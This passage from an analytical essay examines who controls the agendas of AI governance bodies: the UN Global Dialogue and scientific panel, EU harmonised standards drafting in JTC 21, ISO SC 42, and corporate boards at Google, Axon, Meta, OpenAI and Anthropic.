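A strict reading of the consensus model would predict even less, since the states that wanted the least change could have refused any mandate. They probably agreed to one because a refusal would have encouraged the others to leave. Bruun and colleagues noted that governments could take the subject to the Assembly or outside the UN altogether, as they did with the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty, so the states that wanted strong rules also had a reason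 to stay.

The charge of blocking is therefore largely right about the Geneva talks, but it overlooks the effect of the scope clause in the Dialogue's mandate. Removing that clause would have had little effect on the weapons negotiations, but it would have allowed a UN panel of scientists to examine, for example, how reliably AI identifies targets, and to study a dual-use model's civilian and military uses together. Other experts can do some of this work. The UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June 2026, but the centre is not a scientific panel that the Assembly appoints and hears from.

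### What the Dialogue asked, and what it already knew it would discuss

The same resolution settled most of the Dialogue's civilian agenda a year before the first meeting. It lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. In the second draft, the entry on capacity gaps was only those two words. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and China then indicated that they could not support the draft. According to Global Partners Digital, they wanted more help for developing countries. In the third draft, the entry on safety was unchanged, but the entry on capacity gaps had grown to 41 words and covered access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills.

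The resolution also gives all these discussions the purpose of enabling AI to contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. This explains much of the Global Network Initiative's complaint that the Dialogue left no room to ask whether AI works in development projects. The co-chairs inherited from the Assembly the assumption that it does.

Six months of consultations came next. Governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, but transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, as Tanner and colleagues report. The July 2026 programme then had four thematic clusters:

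- AI's opportunities and implications
- bridging the AI divide
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

Each cluster had its own plenary, so the programme reflects neither ranking. The organisers could have arrived at much the same clusters by merging entries in the resolution, without reading any of the 1,500 submissions. Of those entries, only open-source AI and interoperability between countries' rules are missing from the cluster titles. By Dahl's measure, the consultation had little visible power over the list of topics, though it may have influenced speakers or the questions put to them.

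That is weak evidence that anyone suppressed safety or capacity-building, since both had a plenary. But the broad programme did make the Dialogue shallower. If all 193 members spoke for three minutes on a single topic, that would take nearly ten hours of a two-day meeting. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion found the debate abstract and high-level.

Even the topics included in the programme lost a route to a decision. The June 2025 draft called for negotiations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which would take account of the first two Dialogues. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead seek "common understandings on priority areas" as input for a wider review. This change may have limited the Dialogue's influence more than the choice of topics did.

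Despite the scope clause, António Guterres opened the July meeting with a renewed call for controls on autonomous weapons, which he later repeated in Bridgetown.

### A panel that makes no recommendations

The UN repeats the military exclusion in its public description of the scientific panel. The resolution also limits what the panel may do with its findings, asking for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The UN's climate panel works under a very similar formula.

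The AI panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, defended this restraint when they presented the first report in July 2026, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's job of providing evidence. Their worry was reasonable, because the panel already had opponents, who would have found a list of recommended laws easier to attack. The Assembly had voted 117 to 2 in February to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against, and The Republic quoted an American diplomat who called the panel "a significant overreach".

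The drawback is that the panel has no proposal power. Its members can report that AI agents are improving faster than methods for controlling them, but governments decide which remedies to discuss. The panel can still influence how governments understand a problem. Its first report traced the AI divide both to unequal access and to countries' unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, which challenges the idea that poorer countries mainly need more of the technology. The panel also chooses the subjects of its shorter briefs, and the first will cover the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

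The panel's independence is in dispute. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the preliminary report does not establish it. Governments have several ways to influence the panel. Under the final resolution, the secretary-general recommends members, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the General Assembly appoints them. An early draft proposed an independent committee to help oversee appointments, but negotiators dropped it. Ukraine worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, and China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Companies may help fund the panel's work, but the resolution requires such contributions to be public.

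Negotiators also added some protections. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, no more than two may share a nationality or employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, which an earlier draft had only encouraged. The first report also contains some evidence of independence. It drew attention to how much computing power the United States and China control, a finding that neither government had much reason to request. The brief on governance instruments will be a harder test of that independence, because the panel will have to judge whether governments' rules work and avoid recommending alternatives.

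## Who decides which AI standards are written

Europe's standards committees write detailed remedies for problems that others have listed, whereas the UN's scientific panel may describe problems but may not recommend remedies. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those used in workplaces, schools and courts, to manage risks, look after their data and make their systems accurate, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how representative a dataset has to be. The harmonised standards that the committees write fill in many of these details. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act, so most companies will probably treat the standard as law.

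Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards. Their 34 members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has five working groups.

### From the request to the Official Journal

| Step | Who decides | What they can do to a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | European Commission | Put it on the list of standards it wants, or leave it off |
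| Registration as a work item | National delegations to JTC 21 approve proposals; the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC registers them | Turn it down, or make it wait |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group, led by a convenor | Define it narrowly, set parts of it aside, or take a long time |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which vote and collect comments | Ask for changes, or vote against the draft |
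| Formal vote | The same national bodies | Reject the finished text |
| Citation in the EU's Official Journal | European Commission | Refuse to cite the standard, or later restrict or withdraw the citation |

The Commission made its request, known as M/593, in May 2023 and issued an amended version in 2025, after the Act became law. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21 can work on other subjects, but following a standard outside the request does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

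The Commission also chose who would do the work, and it left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards organisation. According to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, the Commission thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

The European Commission's standardisation request covers high-risk systems, while the AI Act leaves most of the detailed rules for general-purpose models to a separate code of practice. JTC 21's agenda therefore includes bias but not loss of control of frontier models, which is roughly the reverse of the position at Bletchley.

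The European Commission has less formal power during drafting. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and it told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content. In practice it still has considerable influence, because it decides whether to cite the finished standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and the level of detail in their requirements.

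The Commission now carries out this check earlier. In November 2025 its representatives confirmed that they would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with help from a JTC 21 task group. The representatives had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements it needed, and the drafters began rewriting much of it. The public will therefore comment on texts the Commission has already helped shape.

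The Commission's power depends on what happens if it refuses a standard. Suppose it wants a bias standard at 7 on a scale of strictness and the drafters want 2. If it considers having no standard as bad as having one at 3, the drafters will write a 3 and it will accept. But if companies are about to face legal duties, having no standard to guide them may seem as bad as having one at 1, and the drafters can write the 2 they wanted.

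The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as an alternative to the drafters' standards. If it could write one with a strictness of 7, and minded the extra delay as much as losing one point of strictness, it would reject any standard below 6. But it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, though it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. That probably weakened its bargaining position with the drafters.

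After citation, national governments and the European Parliament can still object formally if a standard doesn't meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The Technical Board's shortcuts

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. By that autumn they were so late that the Technical Board, which oversees CEN and CENELEC's whole standards programme, intervened twice, as ETUC reported in its November edition.

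On 30 September the Board postponed registering any new proposal not directly linked to M/593 or its amendment. It accepted that some of these proposals met a real market need, but they would have to wait until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments.

This was fairly mild gatekeeping. The Board gave a reason, set a condition for ending the pause and applied the rule to every topic outside the request, whoever had proposed it. The pause also didn't stop everything outside the request. A proposed standard on AI's environmental impact had won approval by November, and the December newsletter lists it as work in progress.

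The rule may have had the odd effect of keeping the working groups that are furthest behind closed to new topics the longest. A new topic's chances would then depend partly on how quickly a group's experts finish unrelated work. In December 2025 the engineering group still had no working draft on either datasets or bias.

The Board's measures of 14–16 October changed who controls the text of the standards. CEN and CENELEC may now publish a standard without a formal vote if the national bodies vote in favour of the draft at the public enquiry. The Board also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments".

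Previously, a working group wrote its standard together. Under the new arrangement, a few members finish a draft and most of the others only comment on it, so proposal power moves to those few. An organisation with one overworked expert is less likely to have someone among them than a company with four experts.

Dropping the formal vote matters because the national bodies vote at the enquiry, before anyone has dealt with the comments. The drafters may then change the text without another vote by the national bodies. As in the US Congress, whoever handles the text last gains influence. However, civil society groups have no formal vote to lose, and industry is strong in the national bodies, so companies also lose a last chance to block a strict standard.

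Some working group experts raised concerns about the decisions. The chair of JTC 21 then worked with the convenors and project leaders to draw up an implementation plan that ETUC says takes these concerns into account. ETUC gives no details of the concerns or the plan, so it is hard to judge how much the chair conceded.

The results in 2026 were modest. In February the Commission was still worried about the delay and had not cited any standards under the Act. On 19 October it announced the citation of EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The public enquiry on the draft had closed nearly nine months earlier, and the original request was more than three years old. The Board's measures may have helped, but this standard was already well ahead of the others. Its working group had agreed unanimously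 on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the Board began the meeting at which it adopted the shortcuts.

### Who gained from the delay?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies should have to follow the rules on high-risk AI only once standards and other support were ready. Under such a rule, anyone who delays a standard also delays the legal duty that depends on it. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EU governments gave final approval to a package of amendments in June 2026. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

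Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying JTC 21 because the companies would rather write standards at the international level. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. That explanation fits the newsletter, which still carried a call for contributions to the dataset standard in December 2025. The risk management group also had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, but judging whether these were obstruction or diligence would require a close look at who sent them.

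So who gained is consistent with the suspicion, but no identifiable act supports it. The extra time before the legal deadline also helps the Commission, because it can send back a weak draft without leaving companies with no standard to follow when the deadline arrives.

### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile one for its January 2025 report. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and included people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others clearly described as taking part. They added a few names from other online sources, such as speakers' biographies.

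Of the 143 people identified, 54 represented corporations and 24 worked for consultancies, together making up 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership. It saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. That is doubtful, because consultants have a much stronger motive than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee.

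The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57. If none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, the corporate share was 78 out of 200, or 39%. If all of them did, it was 135 out of 200, or about 68%. The Commission conceded in the same response that industry was still in the majority, which rules out the low end of that range.

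A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire JTC 21's inclusiveness task group had sent members in March 2025. The membership may have changed, or some groups may have been more likely to reply. The two counts may also differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed the 24 consultants in its count as independents, its corporate share would have fallen to 54 out of 143, or 38%.

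Consultants don't have to disclose publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which classification is better. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to represent them in countries where the companies have no office.

The count is weaker evidence that the biggest American companies dominate. About 13 of the 54 corporate representatives, nearly a quarter, worked for US corporations, the same number as represented civil society. More than half worked for European companies. The case that "Big Tech" dominates therefore rests more on interviews about how the committee works. One anonymous expert had seen people from seven countries make similar points, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager."

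Multinationals can join the national standards body in each country where they have a branch, and those bodies cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies filled more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch national AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home.

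Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They can speak in JTC 21 but can't vote. At a CEN-CENELEC event in January 2026, ETUC (2026) said it could influence votes only through the national bodies, and did not have 34 experts to send to them. It described its right to give a formal opinion on a standard as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

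These organisations have some influence. SBS, a small-business group, provides the convenor of the working group that wrote the quality management standard and is now writing the one on risk management. The convenor judges when the group has reached consensus, and so is well placed to influence the text. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. But ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems mostly to observe, so topics that only ECOS would advocate probably won't get far.

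### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the agendas and minutes of one of JTC 21's working groups and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not receive agendas or minutes directly and held no documents showing who employed the experts.

This answer was narrower than it sounds. In January the Commission had explained that the minutes, which list who attended, were on the committee's online platform, and it later told the Ombudsman that five officials from its AI Office unit had access to JTC 21's folders there. But the platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review its refusal but didn't.

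Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting of standards should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes, and to ensure a better balance of interests, as it must for its own expert groups.

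The Commission answered that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so drafts and minutes are not law. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a good argument against banning people with a conflict of interest, but not against requiring them to disclose it.

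On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her three main reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation.

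The record supports her on the review, since the Commission had examined all the drafts and sent at least one back. But her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. She did not clear companies of undue influence in JTC 21. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

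In April she had noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. These documents matter most to anyone who suspects that JTC 21 suppressed a topic, because they would show who asked for it and who objected. The Commission advises interested people to join their national standards body, which gives them access. They must then keep the working documents confidential, so they can't publish any evidence of suppression they find there.

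### What happened to rights and bias

JTC 21's hardest task is to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements. Harmonised standards had previously covered the safety of products such as toys and medical devices, and nobody had used them to show compliance with rights.

The biggest known dispute was about the meaning of "risk". The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the US and large technology companies pushed hard to use it for the EU AI Act's requirement on quality management. The Commission objected that the standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company might weigh harm to somebody's rights against its own lost profit.

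This attempt to settle a question through wording, deliberate or not, failed when the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, but the European standard is the one that now gives a presumption of compliance.

Bias is a less settled case. Nobody excluded it, since it has its own work item, but the drafting fell behind. In November 2025 ETUC expected a working draft the next month, but in December it gave the date as "late 2025, early 2026". By that December, the quality management draft had been open to public comment for weeks.

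The description of the bias standard in December also raised a question about its scope. The standard was to cover the assessment and treatment of bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If a lender specified its model to offer worse terms to people from certain postcodes because that was profitable, the lender would want the bias, though the borrowers might strongly object to it. The word "including" and a reference to the context of the AI Act mean that the standard could still cover such bias. A final text that defined bias only by what companies want would be strong evidence of a narrowed agenda, but this is only a one-sentence description of an unfinished draft.

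The question of how much bias is too much may also drop out without anyone opposing it. The Commission checks drafts against criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. Each criterion is sensible, but together they favour questions that engineers can answer by measurement and discourage drafters from setting a limit on unequal treatment, which is partly a legal and moral judgment. This is a good example of what Schattschneider called the mobilisation of bias.

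A standard might therefore specify how a company should look for bias and record what it finds, but not when it should stop selling the product. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could tick every box "and then the harm may still be there." Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that standards tend to focus on process and that this can make outcomes harder to enforce.

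The catalogue of risks is the clearest omission because someone had asked for it and the working group decided to set it aside. Experts had already contributed material, but the group wanted to finish the risk management standard sooner and planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. Companies gained a little, since without a catalogue they have more freedom to decide which risks to look for. Everyone who wanted the main standard quickly also gained, and the group promised a separate project for the catalogue. The omission would be grounds for serious complaint if the catalogue never appeared, or appeared only as optional guidance.

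### The international committee

SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC, is the international counterpart of JTC 21 and has a broader agenda. In late 2025 it was working on frameworks for reporting AI incidents, guidance on societal and ethical concerns, AI systems that nudge people's behaviour, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It was also planning to add terms for AI agents to its basic vocabulary.

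Civil society has less of a presence in SC 42 than in JTC 21. The four organisations with a guaranteed place in European standardisation have no automatic right to attend SC 42 meetings. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened some of its working groups. There is no recent count of members, so the claim that large companies dominate SC 42 even more than JTC 21 depends on the accounts of people who have sat on both.

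If companies dominate SC 42, they may have accepted its long list of social topics because its standards often contain only recommendations. Companies have little reason to keep a topic off an agenda if they won't have to follow the resulting standard. An expert on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that lobbying had often kept the international texts from becoming requirements. The standards requested from JTC 21 must contain requirements, so its members have more reason to fight over each topic.

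SC 42 also influences the texts Europeans start from. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give priority to international standards that meet European needs, and in late 2024 more than a third of the standards in preparation at JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international texts, and six of those editors worked for companies. The Commission points out that European experts helped to write some international standards with EU law in mind. Europeans can also reject an unsuitable text, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001, but that took them more than a year.

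The Technical Board's pause applied only in Europe. A company with a new topic could still take it to SC 42 and perhaps bring back a finished text later. A consumer group with the same idea would first need a seat there and the money to send someone.

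## Company advisory boards and the right to raise a question

A company invites experts onto its advisory board and often pays them, so unlike a consumer group on a standards committee, they don't have to find the money to attend. But the company usually also decides what they will discuss.

### Four powers

A board can have up to four powers over a company's decisions:

- **Consultation:** the company must ask for the board's opinion before it decides.
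- **Information:** the board can see the product plans, test results and other material it needs to form an opinion.
- **Initiative:** the board can take up a question the company did not ask, and the company has to answer.
- **Delay or veto:** the board can postpone a decision or stop it.

A company could recruit eight leading psychologists, show them confidential research and ask which of two warning messages would upset teenagers less. Even if the psychologists gave excellent advice and the company followed it exactly, they would still have no way to ask whether teenagers should be using the product.

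The right to raise a question is of little use to a board that doesn't hear about decisions in time. Suppose a company makes ten controversial decisions a year. A board that may raise any question but hears about only three of the decisions in time can discuss at most three. If it hears about nine but may discuss only those the company refers to it, and the company refers two, it can discuss only two. If it hears about nine in time and may raise any question, it can discuss all nine.

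A board with only a veto, like the gatekeeper in the formal models, can preserve the default outcome, but it can't make the company consider a safeguard that nobody has proposed.

### Google and Axon

Google announced an external advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and consider subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 Google employees then signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met.

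The council never had an agenda, so this episode, often cited as a failure of AI ethics, reveals little about agenda control. The fight was about who should sit on the council. The episode does show how easily a company can close a board it created, which gives members of other boards a reason to avoid unwelcome questions.

In 2019 the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022, after long discussion, the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, just after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop attacks in schools.

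Nine of the 12 members resigned, including at least one who must have voted for the police trial. In a joint statement, they said that before the announcement they had pleaded with Axon to hold back. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project within days.

Axon consulted its advisory board about a limited police trial, but then announced a broader plan to put drones in schools, which the board's advice didn't cover. The members had no power to make the company wait while they considered the new plan. Their resignations probably helped to stop the project, although many others also criticized it. Members can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer internal critics.

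### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has a limited right of initiative. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up. Meta can also refer cases, and the Board chooses which of these cases to hear. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless that would break the law.

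The Board has less control over policy. It can attach policy recommendations to a ruling, and Meta must respond to them but need not follow them. It can issue a policy advisory opinion that isn't tied to a case only if Meta requests one. Without such a request, the Board can raise a question about how Meta's algorithms spread posts only through a dispute about a particular post.

Meta does not always answer the Oversight Board's questions. When the Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The unanswered questions included some about how Facebook's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

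In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor on Meta's Oversight Board, told Fortune (2025) that Meta had not consulted the Board about changing the hateful conduct rules. "This actually came as a surprise to us," he said. In its own statement on the end of fact-checking, the Board had welcomed the chance to learn more about the changes in the following weeks, which suggests it didn't know much about them yet.

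The Board decided to use four hate speech cases it already had open to examine Meta's new rules, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. In April it criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as Ammon News' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reported. It also ordered Meta to take down posts containing racist slurs. Meta welcomed the rulings that left posts up or restored them and didn't mention the others, according to BusinessWorld.

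A complaint that Meta shut its Board out meets two of the four tests for a suppressed question fairly easily, because Meta acted without asking and gained by avoiding an argument before the announcement. The complaint does worse on the other two, because the Board took up the hate speech rules itself three months later and Meta could have ignored any earlier advice. Nobody on the Board had made the request required by the first test either, but that counts for little because Meta's secrecy kept members from knowing there was a revision to discuss.

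The end of fact-checking was harder for the Board to review, because closing a programme does not by itself produce a disputed post. In November 2025 Meta did ask for an opinion on Community Notes, the system of user comments that replaced the fact-checkers. It asked how to decide which countries to leave out when it extended the system beyond the United States. The question was useful, but Meta asked it on the assumption that Community Notes would replace fact-checking.

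### Two bodies at OpenAI

OpenAI has a committee that can stop a model's release and a council that can only give advice. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). OpenAI has said that its leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases.

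Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee steps in.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and the legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and is best placed to set its agenda, sits only on the foundation's board, so he is less exposed to this problem.

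OpenAI introduced an advisory body, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, on 14 October 2025. Its members study subjects such as child development, depression and how people use technology. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says their job is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI did not promise to answer the questions or to wait for the council's view, although "pose questions" sounds like a right of initiative. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make."

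Within hours of introducing the council, which had first met the week before, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had left out both the council and OpenAI's staff, who were also surprised by the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

The council was later able to give its opinion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that its eight members unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI continued the work despite the warning, and even though its age checks at one point mistook about 12% of underage users for adults.

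In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely, though it said the feature was still coming. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and also cited internal concerns and technical problems. The council's warning may have been among those concerns, but there's no public evidence that it was the deciding factor.

The council has had more visible influence on the details of safety features. Before OpenAI formally set it up, individual members helped choose which parental controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes working with council experts on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In these cases OpenAI had already decided to build something and wanted help building it well, whereas with erotica the experts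 objected to the decision itself.

The people who knew most about emotional dependence had no veto, and the Safety and Security Committee may not have been able to stop the erotica either. The California agreement gives the committee a veto over model releases, but this was a change in what an existing product would be allowed to write.

### What Anthropic's Trust can put to the company

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no close counterpart among the other boards. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and the long term, not to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

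On paper, the trustees have good access to information. They get advance notice of certain major corporate actions and can ask for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic may refuse a request, for example to protect customers' confidential information or because the cost would be clearly unreasonable. Morley and his colleagues were Anthropic's lawyers and helped design the Trust.

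Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out what the Trust can do about AI models. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send their decision to the board of directors and the Trust, so the trustees normally learn of it after the executives have made it.

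The Trust can then demand that outside experts review all or part of the report, and it must approve the reviewers. This is a limited right of initiative, which Anthropic (2026) added only in April 2026. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, so they could point out a danger that Anthropic had overlooked. They have 30 days to comment, but the policy doesn't require the company to wait for their comments.

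The Trust has a veto in one situation. Anthropic might argue that a risky model is acceptable because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether the argument played a "major role". The officer can therefore influence whether the Trust gets to use a veto meant to check the officer's own decision.

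The trustees can't propose changes to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In July 2026 the Trust appointed the economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee, and Anthropic (2026) said his judgment would help it respond to AI's effects on workforces. If he wanted Anthropic to measure how quickly its models are replacing workers, he could advise it to do so. But the Trust's power to demand a review would be of little use to him, because it applies to Risk Reports, which cover catastrophic risks.

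The trustees also cannot take the matter to a vote of shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that the Trust's special shares carry no vote on general shareholder matters, where the founders have 50.1% of the voting power. The trustees' best route is through the directors they elect, who can raise a subject at board level. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* and loops's *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) together indicate that two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. If the directors refuse, the Trust can replace them, which is a very powerful threat but an awkward way to get an item onto a meeting's agenda.

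Sceptics doubt that the threat would survive a serious conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing for its stock market launch that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check all the trustees' rights. Still, "powerless" seems too strong for a body that can replace most of the directors, at least while shareholders don't intervene.

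The table compares the boards. The rows for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic describe the position in late 2026.

| Board | Must the company consult it? | Can it get information? | Can it raise a question? | Can it delay or stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Google planned to, but the council never met | Never tested | Never tested | No |
| Axon's ethics board (until the 2022 resignations) | Axon consulted it on the police trial, then announced a wider plan | Yes on the trial; little notice of the school plan | It could object, but could not make Axon wait for its advice | No, except by resigning |
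| Meta's Oversight Board | No; Meta did not consult it on the 2025 hate speech rules | It can ask, and Meta has refused some requests | Yes on individual posts; general policy opinions need Meta's request | It can reverse decisions on posts, but not block a policy |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings before major releases | Yes, on safety tests | Yes, on safety and security | Yes, it can halt a model's release |
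| OpenAI's well-being council | No published duty | No published right | It can "pose questions", with no published duty to answer | No |
| Anthropic's Trust | Yes, on changes to the scaling policy | Regular briefings and a broad right to ask | It can demand outside review of Risk Reports, but can't propose policy changes | Only when a decision leans heavily on other companies' risks; it can also replace four of seven directors |

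Of the bodies in the table, only the two that sit inside a company's legal structure, Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's safety committee, have any power to stop a release. The well-being council has the weakest rights of any board still operating, despite its members' expertise.

### Asking the public

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also asked ordinary people how AI should behave. These exercises involve many more people than an advisory board does, but the company or its partners have generally written the questions.

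In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, repetitive or off topic, turned those with wide support into a set of principles, and trained a model on them. About half of the principles overlapped in substance with the ones Anthropic had written.

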